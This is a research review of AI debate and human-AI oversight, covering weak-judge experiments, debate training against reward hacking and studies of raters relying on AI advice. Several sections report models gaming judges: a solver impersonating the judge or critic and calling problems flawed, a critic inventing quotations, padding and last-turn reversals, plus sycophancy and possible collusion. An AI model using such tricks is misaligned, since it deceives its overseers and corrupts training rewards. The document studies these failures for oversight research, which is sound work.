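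| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt, but it remained statistically significant. The two small changes at the bottom of the table were not statistically significant. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer right solutions, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

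Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is alone, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of trusting it. Both conditions failed in the two pairings that showed no gain. The gpt-oss judge largely stopped checking solutions once a critic had commented, which fits DeepMind's suspicion about poor judging. But its critic was also no better than the judge at spotting errors, so the judge had nothing useful to learn from it. Because the two failures occurred together, these results can't show whether poor judging or the weak critic matters more.

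They do help explain some of the 2024 results. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, the debaters could give it little new information. The weaker judges could have learned a lot from a model that was right on 84% of closed questions, but the rules hid which answer that model would have chosen. One copy argued for each answer with equal skill, and the judge had to decide from the arguments alone. In the 2026 test, by contrast, the critic gave its own assessment.

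Because of this difference, the newer result is limited evidence about oversight. Where debate helped, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, a stronger model whose goal was to be right. Nobody tested whether they could resist a critic whose goal was to mislead them. A judge that trusts a capable critic can look the same as one that would detect a lie, as long as the critic is honest.

Rebuttals again made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling answers, one independent critique seems to be enough. The two conditions fit all five pairings, but they are still a hypothesis, because five is a small number and the puzzles were much harder for the judges than the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before relying on debate,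 but doing so requires problems with known answers.

### As the gap widens

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in Elo ratings, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

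Engels and colleagues studied *nested* oversight, a chain in which each model helps to oversee the next, stronger one. DeepMind's plan to have each aligned model help align its successor is one such chain. Smaller steps narrow the gap between each model and its overseer, but they also mean more steps that can fail. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five steps in a five-step chain would succeed only 59% of the time. Debate's lead over the other games is therefore encouraging only if developers can keep the failure rate at each step very low.

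### A weak model in place of a person

Experimenters use weak models in place of human judges mainly because models are cheaper and faster. Khan and colleagues' human judges put in more than a thousand hours, and experimenters couldn't realistically replace five million model calls with questions to people. They can also swap a weak judge for a slightly stronger one and see how the results change, which they can't do with people.

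Model judges are useful for comparing protocols and finding out how they fail. For example, model judges agree with a consultant's mistakes as readily as with its correct answers, so developers can test whether people do the same. This finding doesn't show how often people would make that error.

Models and people sometimes respond to debate in similar ways. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 percentage points, although people started and finished higher. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, found that debate did not consistently help model judges, even recent ones. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Neither model's result would have predicted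 the other's or how people respond.

Some weaknesses of model judges have no obvious human counterpart. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its abilities suggested, and speculated that models prefer text from their own family. A judge trained on much the same data as the debaters may also share their misconceptions. People have other weaknesses, such as fatigue, but they have an authority on what people want that no model has, because a model can only predict it.

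These differences could bias the results in either direction. The experiments underestimate debate if people follow complicated arguments better than weak models do, and overestimate it if people are easier to charm or tire out. Accuracy with a weak model is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on accuracy with a human judge. Kenton and colleagues consider whether people could follow a superhuman AI's arguments at all to be a key uncertainty. Their debaters were far too weak to test this, getting about one in six closed questions wrong.

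## Does training models by debate improve their answers?

Debate training has improved models' answers in some experiments, mainly by keeping them from learning to fool the judge. The best evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026). On mathematics problems, debate training reached an accuracy about 2 percentage points higher than training with the same judge and no opponent. Accuracy then held steady with debate training but fell without an opponent. Several smaller studies from 2026 found that competition between models added little or nothing.

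### Why prompting is not enough

The debate theorems describe debaters that play to win. A model that has only been told to debate relies on habits from its earlier training and misses good objections and good tricks. Experiments with such models, including DeepMind's in 2024, measure a judge's accuracy before anyone has tried hard to fool it.

When the judge's verdict is used as the training reward, the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers, but 90% of those that claim an expert has checked them. A model that has only been prompted seldom makes this claim, so testing it barely reveals the weakness. During training, the model will occasionally make the claim by chance and usually be rewarded for it. The training algorithm then makes the claim more frequent, until it appears in most wrong answers and the judge accepts most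 of them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, a form of specification gaming.

An opponent could counter a false claim of expert approval by telling the judge that no expert has checked anything. But the same judge determines the opponent's reward, so training also teaches the opponent the judge's weaknesses. Only a training experiment can show whether debaters improve faster at exposing errors than at deceiving the judge.

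### How the training works

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model takes the place of the human rater and supplies the reward. Kenton and colleagues added an opponent to this process. Their basic debate has two turns:

1. Alice reasons in private about a problem, then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
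3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses that earned more than others become more likely.

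One model plays both parts, with different instructions for each, and every update affects both. The judge never changes.

When a debate has several turns, the algorithm has to determine which turn affected the verdict. It picks a turn at random, generates a single version of everything before it, and then generates several versions of the chosen turn. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict and compares the rewards. If it picks Bob's turn, for example, it keeps Alice's solution fixed and generates several critiques of it.

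After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer. In a companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) explain that Bob exists only to make the reward more accurate. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob is even allowed to lie, as long as Alice's answers turn out correct and aligned. An AI agent's work on a single task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too much for people to rate quickly, so people would design the rules and check samples of the results.

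### Early attempts

Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained debaters in 2023 without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain, about 4%, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used the QuALITY reading task and hid the story from the judge. They trained the debaters with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and trains it to favour the better one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, Michael reported that debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But the experimenters assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half the time, so the result can't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

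Rein (2024), in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, described a less successful project that used prompted models. Five people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Across two small pilots, they chose correctly in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. Rein thought the models were too bad at lying for the test to be valid, and so did not take the results as evidence against debate. One consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would find one in "Hello world", and it appealed to the function's "metaphorical" analysis of the text. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. Rein concluded that this kind of research needs models that can argue persuasively for wrong answers.

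Before the DeepMind study came out, Elasky and Nakasako observed that nobody had published work that trained language-model debaters by reinforcement learning with a weak judge.

### DeepMind's experiment

The August 2026 study is very probably the debate training that DeepMind announced in 2024. Kenton and colleagues don't mention the announcement, but their work matches it, and four of the eleven authors also worked on the 2024 prompting experiment.

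The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used a private collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

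Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, Alice worked alone and the judge saw only her solution. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training could achieve. Debate and the baseline used the answer key only to measure results.

To detect reward hacking, they measured how closely the judge's verdicts tracked the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *FN* the right answers it rejects, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects and *FP* the wrong answers it accepts. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is

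(*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The coefficient equals 1 for a perfect judge and is about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.63. If she then learns to phrase wrong solutions so that the judge accepts 24 of them, along with 68 right ones, her reward rises to 0.92 but the coefficient falls to 0.29, even though her mathematics hasn't improved. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

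In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy on the test problems peaked and then declined while her reward kept rising. In debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | What the reward depends on | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Weaker judge | 72.6% |
| Debate | Weaker judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
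| Answer key | Correct final answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The percentage is rough because the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but they concede this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

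They consider the steady accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline at its peak and lose only 2 points. Without an answer key, the developer would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop.

### How Alice fooled the judge

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

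Tricks like these can spread quickly because they work on almost any question, whereas a new mathematical skill may help with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the baseline's reward on the training problems rose faster. With the answer key, the model did worse on new problems, which suggests it had learned less that it could reuse. Skill at persuading a judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics.

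In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but she stopped impersonating people. The judge worked through her solution and Bob's critique step by step.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, Alice learned to hack the judge even faster. Requiring her to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and didn't prevent a later decline.

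Slower training could explain some of debate's advantage over the baseline, because it could postpone reward hacking. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Running the baseline at the same lower rate would measure the effect. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because Alice and Bob seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and Alice's accuracy stayed level well after that. The researchers identified this plateau by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other.

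### Weaker judges and bad instructions

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were then least reliable without an opponent, more reliable in two-turn debate, and most reliable when a third turn let Alice reply to Bob. With three turns, Alice's accuracy nearly matched what two turns had achieved with the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from the third turn. DeepMind's 2024 experiment also found no benefit from extra rounds, so rebuttals may matter only if the judge is weak enough to need them or training has made it unreliable.

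In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Debate and the baseline both reached roughly their usual peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be much harder to correct than one that was only instructed to give wrong answers.

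### When the critic fools the judge

The study's most serious failure came in early runs without a word limit, when Bob's critiques grew longer and longer. He won almost every debate because the judge tended to believe long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

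Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but even with the limit, he also quibbled about the wording of problems. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because he was rewarded only for defeating Alice. Against the weakened judge, he made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. The 100-word limit prevents hacking, but it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error, so it may keep some valid objections from the judge.

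Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In four-turn debates, it first agreed with the solution, then turned against it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

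Yet the accuracy of the solutions kept rising, and it finished above that of a model trained without a critic and below that of one trained with an answer key. This is possible because the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so the reward only has to rank solutions well enough. If a harsh judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still get a higher reward on average, and training still favours them. Wells and colleagues had run each method only once and had spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the baseline's, so they treated the result as an early sign that debate can work.

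The researchers attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of the game, because the critic gains nothing by agreeing that a solution is right and it speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic whenever the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or only expose subtler failures.

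Rewarding Bob for telling the truth doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

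### Debate as a way to label rewards

Debate could also improve training without training the critic, which could instead be prompted to comment on each solution before the judge decides its reward. Elasky and colleagues tested part of this idea in May 2026 by measuring how accurate the reward labels would be, without training any models.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's objections. The judges improved mostly at identifying wrong solutions. Their F1 score for this, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, rose by 20.8 to 24.7 points, compared with 4 to 7 points for identifying right solutions.

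Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. They now said the main condition was that the judge have a minimum level of ability. In a discussion of the paper, they conceded that their format isn't truly adversarial and that they hadn't tested it under the pressure of training.

In DeepMind's experiments, Bob could learn to recognise wrong solutions, so he had something useful to tell the judge. Getting the judge to use it was difficult, which suggests that this is the harder of the two original conditions to maintain in training.

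### Experiments in which competition added nothing

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to find out whether training the critic is worthwhile. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored every combination. To imitate a better-trained player, they took several of a player's responses at random and used the highest-scoring one. This costs about $500 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, but it let them strengthen one player at a time.

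On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic raised it again, as in DeepMind's study. But using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says they can't settle whether a stronger critic helps.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues used a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice and got results similar to the baseline's or worse. One possible reason is that training, unlike picking the best of ten responses to a single question, can find a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Another is that the critic from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may already have been good enough.

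Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning*, tested competitive training in law. A model drafted a legal argument, and an earlier copy of the same model attacked it. The model earned extra reward if its argument survived. A program checked the citations on both sides, so neither could win by inventing a case. Kim compared this model with one that had similar training and checks but no opponent. A separate model then judged unlabeled arguments from both. The model trained with an opponent won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. After Kim strengthened the opponent, the result was 32 wins, 32 losses and 2 ties.

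An earlier measurement showed a 29% advantage for competition on 18 cases, but the advantage disappeared when Kim expanded the set to 29 cases. The reward was also flawed because it depended on whether the opponent cited the same authorities as the model answer, when a good opposing lawyer cites different ones. The attack therefore had almost no effect on the reward, which depended almost entirely on how many of the expected authorities the student cited. This version of competition didn't help in the experiment, which Kim describes as too small to rule out a modest benefit.

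In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a more negative result for prover-estimator debate. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on the QuALITY reading task. The players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. A model this small may be unable to split a question about a long story into useful parts, although Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

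### Cooperation instead of competition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose replacing the contest between models with a method borrowed from human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the *crux*, the specific claim or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge checks any agreement they reach or, if they still disagree, settles the narrower dispute.

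On very hard questions from three expert-level tests, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Jiang and colleagues also prove that cooperation is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reasonably well calibrated. The idea behind the proof is that a judge who understands almost nothing can only guess between two opposing experts, but can accept their shared conclusion if they agree.

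The debaters in this comparison could never change their answers, so one of them often had to keep defending a mistake. That makes standard debate easier to beat than a version in which the critic may agree. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If the judge's approval became their reward, both models would gain by agreeing on a convincing wrong answer, whereas debate rewards one of them for objecting. Debate would also fail if the debaters colluded, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that developers can start training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

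### Why the results differ

The results may differ largely because the experiments compared debate with different baselines. DeepMind's baseline relied on a judge that Alice could fool, so adding an opponent could help. Kim's baseline already had a program that caught invented citations. If debate helps mainly by preventing reward hacking, it should add little where the reward is hard to hack. This would also explain why the methods performed about equally well when Wells and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the original Qwen3 model, which could already classify solutions almost perfectly.

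How much the critic can write also matters. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues to the problems, most of which the Qwen3 model could solve before training. But DeepMind's runs without a word limit also ended in judge hacking, so the limit may be just as important. It is unclear why Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs but kept rising in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

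Arnesen, Elasky, Jiang and their colleagues also counted correct verdicts or labels, while the 2026 training studies on mathematics counted correct solutions. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did when the judge rejected good solutions and the solver still improved.

DeepMind's scoring rule may have made debate harder than the theory suggests is necessary. In the theorems, Bob wins by pointing to one false step. Under DeepMind's rule, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. A judge who accepted Bob's objection might therefore still have to solve the whole problem.

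All the gains in solution accuracy from training come from mathematics problems with a single correct answer. DeepMind wants to use debate for "fuzzy" tasks, such as open-ended research and good writing, where a false objection may be much harder to disprove than a claim about arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks with small debaters and a small judge, and using a much stronger model, kept out of training, to measure whether the answers improve. The stronger model would replace the answer key, so the test would be only as reliable as that model's judgement.

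## When does AI assistance make human raters more accurate?

In the Google DeepMind study that tested this most directly, AI assistance made human raters more accurate when it gave them evidence but left the conclusion to them. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to repeat its mistakes. The evidence alone stopped helping once raters had more practice.

The debate theorems assume a reliable human judge, and most debate experiments use a weaker model in place of a human judge. DeepMind therefore needs studies like this one to learn how hurried people respond to an AI's advice.

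### The fact-checking task

Jain, Bridgers and four colleagues describe the study in *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025). The title refers to people and AI judging better together than either does alone. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer for each sentence.

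The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. For a sentence describing strawberries as a good source of vitamin C, for example, it might quote one page for the 40 mg that adults need each day and another for the 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries.

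The AI checked each sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of these attempts were in the right format, and their most common verdict became the AI's rating. Its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with the rating, so if 20 out of 33 agreed, its confidence would be 61%.

The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had no special skill in fact-checking. In the first round, 475 people worked without AI assistance. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the roughly five ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

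### Letting the AI's confidence choose the rater

People can still improve on a more accurate AI if they do better on the sentences it finds hardest. *Hybridisation* combines ratings that people and the AI have made separately. In this study it worked as follows:

1. The AI rates every sentence and reports its confidence.
2. If its confidence is above a threshold, here 62%, the developers use its rating.
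3. Otherwise, they use the majority vote of the human raters.

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on about 60.5% of these (169), while the human vote was right on about 71.3% (200). Using the human vote for these sentences produced a net gain of about 30 correct ratings and raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences, so using the human vote for those too would have lowered overall accuracy.

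Hybridisation worked here because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so 89.3% is somewhat optimistic. But hybridisation also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

### Evidence or a verdict?

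In the second round, the researchers tested whether AI assistance improved human ratings of those 280 difficult sentences. They divided raters from the same pool into ten groups of about 72, spreading those who had taken part in the first round evenly among the groups. One group had no AI assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading.

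*Over-reliance* means that raters do worse with assistance than without it when the AI is wrong. The table compares individual ratings from three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

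The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were about 15 points more accurate when it was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence were 8 points more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The evidence may still be useful when the AI is wrong, because an AI can reach the wrong verdict from good quotations.

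The study's results are stronger against showing verdicts with explanations than for showing evidence. The drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of evidence was less certain (p = 0.023). Evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved accuracy, but it didn't significantly outperform most of the others.

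The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on the AI.

Another group saw a simple debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of raters working alone. This was a weak test of debate because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. Raters also had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition, and may have ignored the debate.

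### Practice removes the benefit

The researchers ran the evidence condition again to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Combining these votes with the AI's ratings gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the votes were unassisted. The researchers present this as a gain from assistance, but people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the new one, while the unassisted votes came from the first round. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

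A later round compared assisted and unassisted raters more fairly by testing both at the same time, from the same experienced pool. Unassisted raters' individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Hybridisation reached almost the same accuracy without assistance (90.3%) as with evidence (90.5%). Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

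Hybridisation was therefore more robust than assistance. A developer who chose a form of assistance after testing it on beginners could make experienced raters less accurate.

### Evidence that arrives after an answer

The order in which people see an answer and the evidence for it may also matter. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

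Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research, though it rose less when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a reason to believe it. Participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Those who also received a list of AI-written research questions did no better, at 73%.

DeepMind's evidence-only raters didn't see the AI's verdict, which may be why the evidence didn't mislead them in the same way. The tasks were also very different. A layperson can check a claim about strawberries much more easily than a point of evidence law. Hiding the verdict isn't always possible. Recchia and colleagues point out that a person checking whether a powerful model is aligned may already believe it is, or may guess the model's answer.

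### Other biases in human ratings

The 2025 safety plan treats bias as a problem for every oversight method. According to research that Shah and colleagues cite, people give extra weight to what they see first or last, agree too readily with statements put to them, judge themselves too favourably, avoid risks and neglect the long term. Raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs may come from *egocentric bias*, the tendency to judge from one's own point of view. A model trained on their ratings can become *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear.

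Reward models also tend to give higher scores to long answers, for at least two possible reasons. Raters may prefer informative answers, which are often longer, and the reward model may then learn to reward length instead of informativeness. Or raters who are tired or can't follow the content may assume that longer answers are better. In either case, a model in training can raise its reward by padding its answers.

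Shah and colleagues suggest that developers either avoid situations in which people are extremely biased or model the bias and correct for it. Hiding an AI's verdict from raters is one way to avoid such situations.

To illustrate such a correction with invented numbers, suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Length alone then multiplies the odds of choosing the longer answer by 60/40, or 1.5. If 55% of raters prefer the longer answer in a new pair, the odds are 55/45, or about 1.22. Dividing by 1.5 removes the bias and leaves odds of about 0.81. Only about 45% of raters would then prefer the longer answer, so the shorter one should get the higher reward.

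This correction works only if the developers know that the answers they used to measure the bias were equally good. If the longer answers were more informative, the correction would remove a preference that raters would endorse on reflection. The size of the bias may also vary with the task and how tired the rater is. Shah and colleagues describe learning a model of the relevant biases as ambitious, and they expect new biases to matter as rating becomes harder.

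### What people add as AI raters improve

Two later studies, which Jain helped to lead, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared the accuracy of people and GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Hybridisation reached only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably predict which ones.

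People looked more useful in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), which collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone and plans that an AI agent might carry out unsafely. A vote of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers deliberately selected tasks on which a model had scored below 70%, so the result doesn't show that people match current AI in general.

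On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect method of choosing between the two would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But in practice, one has to guess which answer to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, hybridisation averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

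Some of the 12.7% may never be recoverable, because a person who flips a coin on two-choice questions will be right on about half of the AI's errors, and nobody could know in advance which half. The overlap in errors is better evidence that people contribute something distinct. People's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with each model's errors, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of about 0.60 with each other.

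Assistance reduced that contribution. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. In another, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table shows how often the human vote was right with and without this help.

| Assistance | Sonnet or Gemini wrong: alone, then assisted | Sonnet or Gemini right: change with assistance |
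|---|---|---|
| Several answers from Sonnet | 36.7%, 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts of the task filled in by Gemini | 36.2%, 21.8% | +11.5 points |

On unsafe plans, where missing an error could be dangerous, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's help. Overall accuracy hardly changed with Sonnet's answers and rose by 2 points with Gemini's help, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the drop. The groups weren't set up to isolate the effect of assistance, so other differences between them may explain part of the change, but the pattern matches the over-reliance in DeepMind's study. The most promising method from that study, giving raters evidence without an answer, remains untested on these tasks.

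A higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean that people are overseeing the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy was lower when conversations were longer. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This would raise the score as long as people still know things the model doesn't, but it wouldn't catch the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

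Jain, Bridgers and their colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate overall. AI raters may still have specific weaknesses that people don't share, and a scheming AI rater might sabotage its ratings. People also still have special authority on human values.

A reader of an earlier summary of this work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues objected that people aren't automatically right about their own values when the question is hard. Their answers vary with context, and they sometimes reject their own answer on reflection. DeepMind's definition of amplified oversight is partly consistent with this point, since the target is the judgement a person would reach after unlimited reflection. A paid rater's quick verdict is evidence of that judgement but can be wrong.

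## How far have the proofs and the experiments informed each other?

So far, the experiments have influenced the proofs more than the reverse. Debates between people exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and theorists responded with prover-estimator debate. But DeepMind's training study used a much simpler game. In the first published attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, neither model clearly learned its role.

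### What each side took from the other

Barnes and Christiano's experiments with debates between people led to prover-estimator debate, the clearest case of theorists taking up a problem found in an experiment.

Theory has mostly given experimenters predictions to check. It suggests that a judge who can't read a text should do about as well after a debate as a judge who can. In October 2024 Shah and colleagues reported that DeepMind's judges without the text did significantly worse. They said that stronger debaters must make judges much more accurate for debate to succeed in the long run, and they planned to train model judges to imitate people better before training the debaters. In DeepMind's August 2026 training study, however, the judge was an ordinary smaller model that stayed fixed throughout.

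The team also expected better theory to change which protocols it tested. That theory came in June 2025, but the 2026 study doesn't use it, even though Brown-Cohen is an author of both papers. The study's game of one solution and one critique is close to the two-turn version of the 2018 game. It has no step for splitting the solution into sub-claims, giving them probabilities or following a single branch. Those features help a judge settle arguments that are too long to read, but the judge in this study could read the whole solution. The simple game was a reasonable place to start, since even it became unstable without a word limit.

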